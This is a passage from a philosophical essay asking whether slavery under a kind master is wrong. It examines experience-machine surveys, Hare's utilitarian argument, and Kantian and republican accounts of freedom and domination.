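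De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the present state of affairs simply because it is the present one. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still defends this explanation and adds that risk aversion may also contribute.

Weijers gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students of philosophy and marketing, and 66 of them, or 84 percent, preferred reality. He then tried to write a story without the bias. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reprints it. A stranger called Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now pick one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on Boris's family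 and friends, assume that the machine worked perfectly, and say what was best for Boris himself. Of 77 students, 54.5 percent chose the machine. (Rowland gives the number as 82, but no whole number of people is 54.5 percent of 82.)

### What status quo bias does to the argument

If people cared about reality for its own sake and nothing else influenced them, their choice should not depend on which life they started in. It does seem to depend on that, so Nozick's argument cannot rest on the original 84 percent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Weijers also found that a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine had rejected part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would not work, so they were answering a different question.

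But status quo bias cannot explain everything. Rowland points out that in De Brigard's version the machine is the status quo, so the bias favors staying in. That makes the result that 54 percent left more significant than it may seem, since they chose a life they knew nothing about over a familiar one that a computer had designed to please them.

Status quo bias also does not explain the whole gap of about 40 points between Nozick's story and the one about Boris. Weijers divides this gap into three steps in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Removing other distractions from the story accounts for 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself accounts for 12, and having the stranger already spend half his time in each life accounts for the last 12. Only the last step changes the status quo directly, although choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias.

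Rowland has a more basic objection to the conclusion that these surveys rescue hedonism. Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable than his real one, so someone could think that reality matters and still advise him to plug in, because the extra pleasure matters more. To test whether people give reality any weight, the two lives must be equally pleasant. Rowland gave this version to 81 people he recruited online, and 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

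Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls a serious mistake. The omission is less damaging than that suggests, because people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

The entry's other objection is harder to answer. If choosing reality means giving up no pleasure, even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should choose it, in case reality matters too. Rowland reports that most people explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself, which suggests that few of them chose it only as a precaution. But his survey cannot show how much pleasure they would have given up for it.

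Basil Smith, another philosopher, thinks people in these stories are mainly trying to keep their relationships, which would be a sensible aim rather than a bias. Weijers tested this with larger samples of American adults. When he offered them a machine with no other real people in it, 42 percent of 140 said they should accept. When he added that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never see them again, 68 percent of 101 accepted.

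Weijers concludes in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) that people matter more to us than reality does, and that even simulated friends are better than none. This counts against Nozick's emphasis on reality but does not help hedonism much. Most people in the first survey still turned down a far more enjoyable life, and if they did so to stay with their real friends, they cared about something other than how their lives would feel.

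The surveys therefore support a weaker claim than Nozick's. Many people give some weight to things besides their own feelings, but a large minority, and sometimes a majority, will give those things up for enough pleasure. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, also compared the machine with less disruptive offers, such as a pill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, 29 percent accepted the machine and 53 percent accepted the pill. The pill changes how people feel but leaves them in touch with the world, so people seem to reject the machine partly because they would lose that contact.

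None of these experiments was about slavery, and reality is not the same as freedom. Weijers came closest to testing the value of freedom by accident, when he reworded the Boris survey. In an earlier version, he wrote that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 75 of 124 students (60 percent) chose the machine. He later changed this to say that people only felt as if they made such decisions, and the share fell to 54.5 percent. A drop is what one would expect if people valued deciding for themselves, but different students took each version, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

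### Hare's two islands

In *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979), Hare argued that slavery could, in principle, be the better arrangement, even though he had been a forced laborer himself. The Japanese army captured him at Singapore in 1942 and put him to work on the railway from Siam to Burma.

Stephen Clark summarizes Hare's argument in *Slaves and Citizens* (1985). Hare imagines two neighboring islands. On Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of everyone and uses no cruel or unusual punishments. On Camaica, the citizens are free but very poor, and they regularly ask to become slaves on Juba. Juba's plantation workers are slaves by Hare's definition because the law alone fixes what rights they have, they play no part in making it, and they have no right of appeal against their owners. In this respect they are like the woman with the kind master.

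Hare concedes that it would be right not to abolish slavery on Juba. Given his theory, he could hardly say anything else. He thinks morality requires giving equal weight to everyone's preferences, and the Camaicans who try to become slaves show which life they prefer. If abolition would make Juba like Camaica, it would leave nearly everyone with less of what they want. (This is a claim about keeping an institution that already exists. Enslaving free people in order to create a Juba would have costs of its own.)

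But Hare denies that there are places like Juba. He thinks that, given human nature, masters are unlikely to treat their slaves humanely. Even those who start well will gradually become corrupt, and the misery that follows will cancel out any advantages. So he concludes that slavery is wrong because in practice it generally increases misery, not because it violates fundamental human rights.

Hare was not embarrassed by this dependence on facts. The online discussion *Slavery and Utilitarianism* quotes him as writing that utilitarianism, unlike some other theories, "is exposed to the facts", and that a utilitarian has to study how slavery works before he can show that it is wrong. This view has some merit, because evidence can refute a slave owner's claim that his slaves are better off, and a utilitarian has a reason to collect that evidence.

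### How much abuse would make slavery worse

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose a well-treated slave has a welfare of 70, a poor free person has 40, and an abused slave has −50. If the chance that a master turns abusive is *p*, the average slave can expect

70 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* = 70 − 120*p*.

This equals the free person's 40 when *p* is 0.25. The average slave has more than the free person if fewer than one in four masters are abusive, and less if the share is higher. When 10 percent of masters are abusive she has 58, and when 40 percent are she has 22.

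Hare argues that corruption increases *p* over time. If 5 percent of masters are abusive in the first year and the share grows by 5 points a year, slavery loses its advantage in the fifth year. A visitor who saw only a new and well-run plantation might therefore misjudge slavery.

The calculation also compares only two options, and a third could change the answer. If the elite on Juba manage so well, they could presumably run the same plantations with free workers. If those workers had a welfare of 75, slavery would be the worse option even if no master were ever abusive. Slavery looks good in Hare's story partly because the slaves have competent managers and the free people have incompetent ones.

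Averages also don't show how welfare is distributed. At the break-even point, 75 out of every 100 slaves have 70 and the other 25 have −50, the same total as 100 free people with 40 each. A utilitarian has to regard the two outcomes as equally good. The 25 might object that the others' comfort doesn't compensate them, especially if nobody asked whether they wanted to take the risk.

Freedom is the most important omission in the case of the kind master. Suppose being a slave makes a life worse by 18 points, whatever else happens in it. The average slave can then expect 52 − 120*p*, and slavery breaks even with poverty at a 10 percent chance of abuse. If the loss is more than 30 points, slavery is worse than poverty even when every master is kind. A consequentialist with an objective list can therefore condemn Juba if freedom is on the list and has enough weight. Hare could add those points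 only if the slaves themselves preferred to be free, and the queue of Camaicans suggests that they don't.

### Two levels of moral thinking

Most people feel that slavery on Juba would still be wrong. To explain why this feeling does not count against him, Hare builds on the contrast between a criterion and a decision procedure by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person works out what would best satisfy everyone's preferences. At the intuitive level, a person follows simple principles without calculating. Hare calls the first kind of thinker an "archangel" and the second a "prole", but everyone plays both roles at different times.

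People are supposed to use critical thinking to choose which simple principles to adopt. Hare distinguishes the good that would result if people succeeded in following a principle from the good that would result if they tried to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a rule that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. Such a rule might do more good than a flat ban if everyone applied it correctly, but people who are good at deceiving themselves would also apply it to marriages that weren't breaking up. A rule that permits slavery when it benefits the slaves has the same defect, because the owners would be the ones applying it. So an archangel would tell human beings to reject slavery outright and to be horrified by it.

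If that is correct, people's horror at Juba is not evidence against utilitarianism. It doesn't support utilitarianism either, since someone who thinks slavery violates a right would expect the same reaction. Hare has shown how a utilitarian can explain the feeling away, which is useful if there are independent reasons to be a utilitarian but doesn't help much otherwise.

Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie doubted that one person could think at both levels. Someone who hates slavery sees it as something nobody should do to another person. It is hard for her to keep seeing it that way while believing that her hatred is only a device for producing good results. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the general principles of war all at once. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, this works for rules of thumb, which a commander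 drops as soon as they stop being useful. But Hare thought people should feel some compunction about breaking a moral principle even when breaking it is right.

This matters most in Juba. A Juban official who accepts Hare's theory knows that the rule against slavery exists to protect people from bad masters, and he can see that the masters on his island are good. He might still refuse to own anyone, but the theory gives him no reason to refuse that applies to the people he would own.

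### Clark's reply, and masters who are not human

Clark, who has more sympathy for anarchism than for government, notes that Camaica's condition in Hare's story results from inefficient government, not from anarchist principle. The Camaicans have rulers too, so the story shows that people might prefer a competent ruler to an incompetent one, rather than slavery to freedom. The first half of Hare's definition also implies that anyone who lives under laws she has no part in making is some way towards being a slave. Most subjects of most governments in history have lived under such laws, so people who move from Camaica to Juba may not be giving up as much freedom as the story suggests.

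Clark also cites a remark from one of J. R. R. Tolkien's letters, that "the most improper job of any man, even saints, is bossing other men". If Tolkien is right, a master's job is wrong however kindly he does it. A utilitarian will ask why the job is improper if everyone is better off when a saint does it. Tolkien's remark does not answer that question, but it is a clear statement of what Hare has to deny.

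Many people object that Hare's account makes the wrong of slavery depend on the failings of masters. On this view, a slave's complaint against a kind owner is roughly that he might become cruel, though she might think it a better complaint that he owns her.

Hare could compare the kind master to a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. The driver acted wrongly because he risked hurting someone, and a human master who keeps a slave takes a similar risk with the slave's life. But like the hedonist's worry that a master might change, this reply does not apply to a master who is certain to stay kind.

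Hare's objection to slavery therefore does not apply if the master has no human weaknesses, whether that master is an angel or a superintelligent AI. People deciding whether to accept such a master could still easily misjudge the chance of abuse. But if they had good reason to think the chance was near zero, and life under the master would satisfy more preferences than any alternative, Hare would have to tell them to accept.

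An objective-list theorist can count slavery as worse for the slave in more cases, but not in all. If a poor, free life is worth 40 points and losing one's freedom takes away 40, a slave whose master offers a life otherwise worth 70 is left with 30 and would be better off poor and free. If he offers one worth 90, she is left with 50 and is better off as a slave. To rule out every such offer, the theorist would have to say that no amount of other goods can make up for the loss of freedom, which implies that even a starving Camaican is better off where he is than as a well-fed slave.

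## Deontological views: wronging someone who is not hurt

Deontologists can reject the generous master's offer without claiming that freedom is worth more than all other goods put together, because their objection doesn't depend on how the slave's life goes on balance. If she has a claim against being owned, her master violates it whether her life with him is worth 70 points or 90, just as someone who takes a stranger's car without asking wrongs the stranger even if he leaves a better one in its place. The difficulty is showing that she has such a claim. The most influential attempt comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant.

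### Using someone merely as a means

Kant's formula of humanity, from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. He used "humanity" to mean, roughly, the ability to set purposes for oneself and act on them. Treating someone as an end means, at a minimum, limiting what one does to her because she has purposes of her own.

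The formula does not forbid using people. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get to the station, and this is permissible because the driver has agreed to the trip for her own reasons. Kant's example of merely using someone is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. The lender can't agree to the man's actual plan, because it only works if the lender doesn't know about it.

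A person can benefit from being used merely as a means, so a master who looks after his slave well may still be merely using her. *Does Victimless Damage Exist?* (Cabezas 2020) mentions the French play and film *Le dîner de cons*, in which a man feels flattered by attention that is really mockery. Suppose such a man goes to a dinner, enjoys the food and makes some useful contacts. He is better off for having gone, but his hosts have still used him as entertainment. Conversely, a volunteer in a drug trial who receives the placebo may gain nothing, but if she knew this could happen, the researchers have not merely used her.

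In *The Wrongness of Rape*, the legal philosophers Gardner and Shute (2000) give a simplified version of Kant's argument for why it is wrong to use people merely as a means. A hammer is valuable because it is useful to people. Its usefulness would not matter unless people mattered, and people can't matter only because they are useful, or the explanation would be circular. So people must have some other kind of value, and anyone who uses a person while ignoring that value treats her as a thing.

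A hedonist can accept most of this argument. He agrees that hammers matter because people matter, but he thinks people matter because they feel pleasure and pain. The argument rules out using people painlessly only if respecting a person means respecting her decisions as well as her feelings.

### Independence from another person's choice

Kant makes this addition in his later work on law, the *Doctrine of Right*. In a passage quoted in Valentini's *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, Kant says that human beings have only one innate right, the right to freedom, as far as everyone else can have the same freedom. He defines freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice".

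In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein takes this to mean that nobody may be another person's master. People are free in this sense if they themselves decide how to use their means, including their bodies, abilities and belongings. A slave with a benevolent master may have many options, but Ripstein considers her "no less unfree", because she has all of them at her master's discretion.

People can fail to get what they want without losing this kind of freedom. In one of Ripstein's examples, which Valentini discusses, Sam opens a shop next to John's and takes his customers by charging less. Zanitelli (2022) quotes another in *Freedom as Non-Domination and Private Law's Autonomy*, in which a man takes down an old garage and the sunlight kills the mushrooms that his neighbor was growing in its shade. John and the neighbor are worse off, but nobody has wronged them, because they had no right to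 the customers or the shade. Such cases make it less surprising that someone might wrong a person without harming them.

Ripstein lists three ways to interfere with a person's independence: depriving her of her means, making her pursue purposes she does not share, and using her means for such purposes. Using a person's means without asking may leave her exactly as well off as before, as in the case of the nap.

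### What the undetected nap is meant to show

Ripstein invented the intruder with the hairnet for *Beyond the Harm Principle*, a 2006 paper about what the law may forbid. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows the law to restrict people only to prevent harm to others. Mill also wrote that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds. Ripstein argues that anyone who takes this sovereignty seriously must give up the harm principle. The nap is one of his main pieces of evidence, because most liberals would want the law to forbid it even though it harms nobody. Spena (2010), in *Harmless Rapes?*, quotes Ripstein's proposed replacement for the harm principle, which allows the law to restrict people only to secure their independence from each other.

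The harm principle has many versions, as Edwards points out in *Harm Principles*, and the nap does not refute all of them. In *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, Tadros (2011) distinguishes the idea that the law should not punish harmless conduct from the idea that it should punish conduct only if doing so prevents harm. The nap is a counterexample to the first idea but not clearly to the second, since a general ban on entering other people's homes prevents a lot of harm.

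Judges treated harmless trespass as a wrong long before Ripstein. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an 1835 North Carolina case reprinted in the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man entered someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge told the jury that this was not trespass. The higher court disagreed and held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass. But it also said that the law infers some damage from any such entry, so the judges may have felt that a wrong needs at least a token harm.

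### Gardner and Shute's case

Gardner and Shute use a much graver case, in which a man rapes a woman who is unconscious from drink or drugs. He does not injure her, and she never learns what he did. He tells nobody, and he dies immediately afterwards in an accident that would have happened anyway, so nobody else becomes afraid. Gardner and Shute define harm as a change for the worse in someone's life and prospects. By that definition he has harmed nobody, but they have no doubt that he wronged her.

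They use the case to show that harm is not what fundamentally makes rape wrong. They say that the harms rape causes may make it immeasurably worse, and they do not suggest that it is usually harmless. The philosopher Cressida Heyes, who writes about real assaults on unconscious women, describes how such an assault can leave the victim unable to sleep restfully, and she objects to how people trivialize these crimes.

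Gardner and Shute's main argument starts from what rape victims suffer, rather than from anyone's reaction to an imaginary case. Much of this suffering, such as humiliation and loss of trust, depends on how victims judge what someone did to them. If the suffering were the only thing wrong with rape, a woman who felt violated would be mistaken, because apart from her feeling there would be nothing to object to. Gardner and Shute think that calling her mistaken adds insult to injury. Her reaction is reasonable, so she must be reacting to a wrong that already exists.

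The argument does not apply to physical pain, since a burn victim's pain is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. A defender of the suffering view could also say that distress is bad even when it is unreasonable, since it is cruel to frighten someone with a harmless spider. This would explain why a rapist who causes distress acts wrongly, but it would treat his victim's distress as unreasonable, like the fear of the spider. Few people would accept that, so the argument is stronger evidence against the suffering view than the nap example is.

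*Rethinking the wrong of rape* (2021) questions whether the case is harmless. It argues that Gardner and Shute rely on an outdated idea of trauma, which confuses the judgments a victim makes afterwards with the nervous system's automatic response to a threat. Someone could stipulate that the woman's body did not respond at all, but this would take the case even further from real life. The argument about reasonable reactions is less vulnerable to this objection, because it relies only on reactions that involve judgment.

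Gardner and Shute follow Kant in explaining the wrong without appealing to harm: the man used a person as if she were a thing. They reject the suggestion that he wronged the woman because she owns her body and he used it without permission. People own houses and tools, which are valuable mainly because they are useful, but a person's body is part of her. They also think the suggestion concedes too much to the rapist, who could reply that he was making better use of the body than she was at the time.

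Ripstein's explanation fits this case less well. He thinks that touching an unconscious person takes over her powers. Tadros finds this view odd, because a person in a coma has no power to do anything.

### Wrongs that have no victim

The homeowner and the unconscious woman each have a personal complaint, although they will never know it. This distinguishes their cases from what the American philosopher Joel Feinberg called "harmless wrongdoing" in his 1988 book of that title, though the two are easy to confuse. Feinberg was interested in acts that people consider immoral even though they wrong nobody in particular, and so give nobody a personal complaint. A standard example is private sex between consenting adults whose neighbors disapprove.

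Cabezas quotes Feinberg as saying that in one sense of the word, harming someone is much the same as wronging her, which means violating her right without justification or excuse. In that sense, Ripstein's intruder does harm the homeowner. Spena also wants to understand harm in a way that rules out harmless rape. Philosophers can use the word this way, but then they can't also use harm to explain why an act wrongs someone. This usage also doesn't help the view that only suffering matters, because the victim still has not suffered.

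### Claims that seem to protect no interest

The main objection to such claims is that they look arbitrary if they protect no interest. If a woman claims a right that nobody in Portugal whistle on Tuesdays, but admits that the whistling makes no difference to her, people will not take the right seriously. Hare, in *Wrongness and Harm*, thought that even philosophers who seemed to disagree with him based their moral judgments on the good or harm that acts do to people's interests. Gardner and Shute themselves accept that a wrong against a person is based on some interest of hers.

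It is also hard to say how serious a wrong is without mentioning interests. Gardner and Shute point out that shaking someone's hand requires her consent too, so a lack of consent cannot explain why rape is so much worse than an unwanted handshake. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* raises a similar problem for people who think we own our bodies. If that ownership protected us equally against every intrusion, it would forbid pollution that might slightly irritate someone's skin.

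One reply is that the claims protect an interest in authority rather than in how things turn out. David Owens holds that people have an interest in authority for its own sake, that is, in being the one who decides what others may do, such as who may use their bed. This reply can explain why some wrongs are worse than others, because authority over one's own body matters far more than authority over a bed.

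It is less clear that the intruder sets this interest back. He ignores your authority over your home, but you still have it, just as a general keeps her rank when a private disobeys her. Owens's defenders could say the interest is in having one's authority respected. But that is close to an interest in not being wronged, which cannot explain why the nap wrongs you. The reply works better for slavery, because a master does more than ignore his slave's authority over herself on one occasion. In law, he holds that authority instead of her.

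Other deontologists say that a claim can express a person's status without serving any interest. They often use this idea to answer the paradox of deontology: if killing an innocent person is so terrible, why is it wrong to kill one to prevent five other killings? *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (2015) defends the answer that people are inviolable, meaning that others may not kill them even for the sake of a better result. A person has this status even if a murderer ignores it, but nobody would have it if it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings.

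A critic will object that this restates the claim without explaining it, because it leaves open why people have that status and why it covers beds but not whistling. Ripstein answers that the innate right gives each person only as much independence as everyone else can have too. People can all have the right to keep strangers out of their beds. But a woman who could forbid others to whistle would be controlling their lungs and lips, and people could not all have that kind of control over each other and still be independent.

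Valentini objects that this answer is circular. On Ripstein's account, people are independent if they can use their own means for their own purposes. When the police stop a thief, they prevent him from doing what he wants with what he has, but nobody thinks they violate his right to freedom. To explain why not, we have to know which things are rightfully his, so we need a theory of rights before we can tell who is independent. Independence therefore cannot be the source of all rights. The nap example has the same problem, because the intruder might not be violating any right of yours if people in your village had always agreed that travelers could sleep in empty houses.

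The objection is weaker for bodies. Ripstein holds that people have to acquire beds, but their bodies are theirs from the start. Hardly anyone needs a complete theory of justice to be confident that a woman's body does not belong to her neighbor.

Even so, independence is probably not the only thing that makes acts wrong. Tadros argues that the criminal law needs both harm and sovereignty. An account based only on harm has trouble with people who want to make sacrifices. If a man wants to give a kidney to a stranger and his brother locks him up to prevent it, the brother may have done him good but has still wronged him. Sovereignty alone also has trouble with babies and others who lack the capacity for it, since they plainly need protection from harm.

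### Whether risk or a useful rule explains these wrongs

Consequentialists can use the risk of harm to explain why real acts like these are wrong even when no harm results. Alan Wertheimer suggests, in a passage that Spena quotes, that an act can be wrong because it is likely to harm someone, even if it turns out not to. A real intruder takes the risk that the owner might come home early, and a real rapist cannot be sure that his victim will not wake up or find out later.

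Spena replies that in Gardner and Shute's case harm is unlikely even at the time of the act. The risk explanation also implies, oddly, that precautions would make these acts less wrong. The hairnet would count in the intruder's favor, which is perhaps tolerable, but so would anything a rapist did to make sure that his victim never found out.

An appeal to useful rules does better, and Gardner and Shute themselves use one to show that the harm principle allows the law to forbid the rape in their case. They argue that the law may forbid an act that is harmless in itself if allowing it would lead to harm. If the law did not forbid rapes like this one, there would be more violations of people's sexual autonomy, and many people, mainly women, would live in greater fear.

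Spena doubts that this argument works. When thousands of people each pour a little poison into a river, the harm adds up because each of them adds some, but a thousand harmless acts add up to no harm. Gardner and Shute therefore need evidence that allowing the harmless acts would lead to more acts that do harm, and Spena says they have not provided enough. This demand for evidence seems too strict, because courts could not administer an exception for rapes that nobody will ever discover, and many of the men who relied on it would be wrong that their victims would never find out.

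A useful rule may be enough to explain why the nap is wrong. Gardner and Shute describe an estate agent who lets himself into a client's house and takes some old clothes from the attic for a charity shop. The client had forgotten the clothes and never finds out. They think the agent violates the client's rights, but that the client has those rights only because a general system of property is good for everyone. Using a bed in an empty house is not very different. Consequentialists can give the same explanation, and can even explain why the complaint belongs to the owner, since the rule works by giving owners control.

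This explanation is less convincing about the unconscious woman. It implies that the man wronged her because he broke a rule that usually prevents suffering, and that she would have no complaint if an exception could be allowed without ever causing suffering. A utilitarian like Hare can reply that people's reactions are no guide to such strange cases. But Gardner and Shute's argument about reasonable reactions starts from ordinary victims, so this reply does not answer it.

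### Ownership, use and authority in the kind master's house

Slaves are usually owned, used and ruled by the same person. Gardner and Shute explain the wrong of slavery mainly by the use. A master who makes a woman cook for him without caring whether she agrees is using her, however well he treats her. But the kind master in the strictest version of the story gives his slave no work, so he does not use her.

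Gardner and Shute think that owning people is closely connected with treating them as tools. Some kind masters might regard a slave as something to use when they need it, but a reluctant owner whom the law forbids to free his slave does not. If anyone treats her as a tool, it is the people who keep that law in force.

Ripstein, in *Property and Sovereignty*, describes ownership as a kind of authority, because owners get to tell other people what to do within the scope of what they own. Someone who owns a woman can tell her what to do with her own body. Without this authority, ownership would mean little. Suppose a forgotten statute said that redheads belonged to the king, but every court treated them as free citizens. The redheads might find the statute insulting, but they would not need the king's permission for anything.

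The kind master's slave does need permission. She can go to the market, but only because he has not forbidden it, and this remains true however well he behaves. Her loss of authority over herself is therefore the best candidate for what is wrong in his house. (Whether she could give up this authority by agreeing to be a slave is a further question.)

For a Kantian, the master's power over her violates her rights even if he never uses it, because the law gives him a right to hit her. The mere ability to hurt her is not enough, since a strong neighbor has that too, without any right to use it, and does not wrong her by being strong. This complaint is narrower than Pettit's, which also covers power without a legal right.

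Every form of interference on Ripstein's list is an action, and the kind master does nothing, so there is still a gap. The best way to close it is to say that the law deprives the woman of her means by assigning her body to him, and continues to do so as long as it is in force. On this view, lawmakers bear much of the blame, and so does a master who could free her.

Valentini's objection applies here too. If being unfree means being deprived of something one has a right to, the woman's unfreedom cannot be used to show that she has a right not to be owned. Valentini adds that this definition has strange implications, for example that a justly imprisoned criminal is not unfree. If being unfree just means needing someone else's permission, the woman is clearly unfree, but so is a child or a soldier, and we still have to explain why her situation is wrong.

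A Kantian can answer that the innate right is a right to equal freedom. The woman needs the master's permission to live as she likes, but he does not need hers. As long as he owns her, they cannot both have the independence he has. This is true however she feels and however he behaves, so the inequality exists even when the master is kind. This answer will not persuade someone who thinks that equal independence matters only because of its effects.

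The answer is clearest when the master has a legal title, but Ripstein also objects to some dependence that does not come from one. In an example of Ripstein's that Zanitelli discusses, a person has no land and others own all of it, so she needs someone's permission even to stand still. Ripstein compares the position of the very poor to that of a slave or serf, although the landowners may not have violated anyone's rights, and he thinks the state has to do something about such poverty. Zanitelli argues that Ripstein is using two ideas of independence, one about people's legal rights and the other about whether they can in fact pursue any purpose without someone else's agreement. Zanitelli thinks the second idea turns independence into a goal for the law to promote, which brings Ripstein closer to the consequentialists he opposes.

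The two ideas lead to different conclusions about a ruler who has overwhelming power but no legal right to use it. If his subjects have equal legal rights and he always respects those rights, they have no complaint against him under the legal idea. They still have one under the factual idea if they could not pursue any purpose unless he tolerated it.

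## Republican and egalitarian views: what is wrong with a kind master

Republicans side with this ruler's subjects because they think his power makes people unfree even if he has no legal right to it and never uses it. The idea goes back to Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave, who depended on the will of a *dominus*, or master. In his draft *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains that the Romans considered slaves unfree no matter how much latitude their masters gave them.

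### Pettit's three conditions

Pettit gave his best-known definition of domination in his book *Republicanism* (1997). One agent dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold:

1. He is able to interfere with the other.
2. His power to interfere is arbitrary.
3. This power extends to certain choices open to the other.

Interference means removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it to her, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The kind master has never interfered with his slave, but the republican definition of domination requires only that he be able to. He could lock her in, punish her for visiting her sister, or tell her falsely that the road to her sister's village is flooded.

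Pettit adds that a person can dominate someone only if he knows he has the means to interfere with her, because otherwise he isn't really able to. A man who inherits a woman without being told does not dominate her until he finds out. The woman doesn't have to know that she is dominated. Suppose she grows up thinking she is free and learns at forty that a neighbor has knowingly owned her all along. On Pettit's view she was unfree for all those years, although she never worried about it.

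Pettit's second condition calls power "arbitrary" when it is unchecked, so that its holder can use it more or less as he pleases. The word is misleading because in everyday English an arbitrary decision is a capricious one, and the kind master is never capricious. In Pettit's sense, the word describes the master's position without already condemning it.

Someone can interfere without having unchecked power. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) gives the example of a man who wants to drink less and hands you the key to his alcohol cabinet, making you promise to return it only with 24 hours' notice. When you make him wait, you interfere with his choice, but on his own terms, so you don't dominate him. If you kept the key because you had decided for yourself that he should drink less, you would dominate him, however kind your motive.

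Republicans disagree about what counts as a check. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) describes three views. Frank Lovett thinks power is arbitrary if it is unconstrained. In his early work, Pettit called power arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people subject to it. In his recent work, he calls it arbitrary if those people do not control it. The kind master's power is arbitrary on all three views, because no one forces him to look after the woman's interests. If a strict court made sure that he always did what was best for her, his power would no longer be arbitrary by Pettit's early standard. It would still be arbitrary by his recent standard, because she would control neither the master nor the court.

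The third condition limits the definition to certain choices. A colleague who always gets to the kitchen first has unchecked power over whether you get the last biscuit, but nobody would call that servitude. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the "basic liberties", his term for the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society. His examples include managing your own affairs, moving house, associating with others and making contracts. The law has to define these liberties so that everyone can exercise them at once, a requirement similar to that of Kant's innate right. The kind master can interfere with all of them, so his slave meets the three conditions about as fully as anyone could.

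Nobody can be completely secure against other people, so Pettit proposes the eyeball test for how much security is enough. People pass if they can look others in the eye without any good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere. The test depends on the reasons people have rather than on how they feel. A timid person may fear someone who can do nothing to her, and a defiant slave may fear nobody despite having every reason to. So the woman's contentment does not show that she passes.

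### Why kindness does not make her free

Pettit says, in a sentence that Simpson quotes, that freedom requires independence from other people's will, "even the goodwill of others". He compares a person with a benevolent master to someone in a building where all the doors are open but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he chooses. The doorkeeper's moral convictions do not make the person inside free, since he could still act against them out of weakness or malice. Only an external check on the doorkeeper would do that.

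According to Simpson, Pettit allows one exception, for an inner obstacle that disables a person in the way a phobia does. Under this exception, a master who cannot make himself interfere, as a man with a phobia of heights cannot make himself climb a ladder, does not dominate the woman, because he has no capacity to interfere. A master who could interfere but never will still dominates her. The two masters would behave identically all their lives, so whether the woman is free could depend on a fact about her master's psychology that nobody ever discovers.

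Republicans often argue that a slave has to stay in her master's favor, and Ober points out that servants look over their shoulders. Neither point applies to a woman who knows that her master will never interfere. She also seems to have no good reason to fear him, so she may pass the eyeball test even though she meets all three conditions for being dominated. The case against the kind master then rests only on the claim that she is ultimately subject to his will.

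### Power and the probability of its use

Defenders of negative liberty, who think freedom is the absence of interference, reply that power matters only through the probability that someone will use it. The best-known defenders of this reply, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that a typical slave is less free than other people even when nobody is beating her, because fewer combinations of actions are open to her. If she must stay on good terms with her master, for example, she can go to the market, but she can't insult him in the morning and go to the market in the afternoon. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* describes the reply as a claim that freedom as non-interference covers more than either side had thought. It also identifies a forerunner in the eighteenth-century philosopher William Paley, who thought that people worried about domination were confusing freedom with the security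 of freedom.

Kramer uses the example of a gentle giant to show how someone can have power over others without making them less free. As Icardi (2025) retells it in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, the giant could interfere with a whole community whenever he liked, but he doesn't want to and goes to live on a nearby hill. Kramer thinks the giant's presence makes the villagers no less free, because the chance that he will interfere with them is tiny. Kramer can say the same about a slave whose master is certain to leave her alone.

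Pettit answers that a person under someone's power has two things to worry about. An example with invented numbers separates them. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a master will interfere with his slave this year. A free woman has a 10 percent chance of coming under a stranger's power to the same degree this year, and if she does, there is a 10 percent chance that he will use that power. Her chance of suffering interference is therefore also 1 percent (0.10 × 0.10). If interference would reduce either woman's welfare by 200 points, each has an expected loss of 2 points.

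Among 100 women in either position, we would expect one to suffer interference. But all 100 slaves live under someone's power, compared with only 10 of the free women. Carter and Kramer consider the two positions equally bad. Pettit agrees that both women have the same reason to worry about interference, but he thinks the slave has a further reason for concern because another agent actually has power over her. If each woman's risk of interference fell to one in ten thousand, the slave would still live at her master's discretion, while the free woman would have almost nothing to complain about.

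The example shows that the two women's situations differ, but not that the difference matters. Carter and Kramer can accept every figure in it and still deny that anyone should care how many women are under someone's power when equal numbers suffer interference. To test who is right, we can make the free woman's position riskier. If the stranger had a 20 percent chance of using his power, her risk would be 2 percent and her expected loss 4 points. Anyone who cares only about the probability of interference should then prefer to be the slave. If you would still rather be the free woman, and not because you are imagining a worse master than the one described, you think subjection matters in itself. Pettit does not say how much extra risk would be worth taking to avoid subjection.

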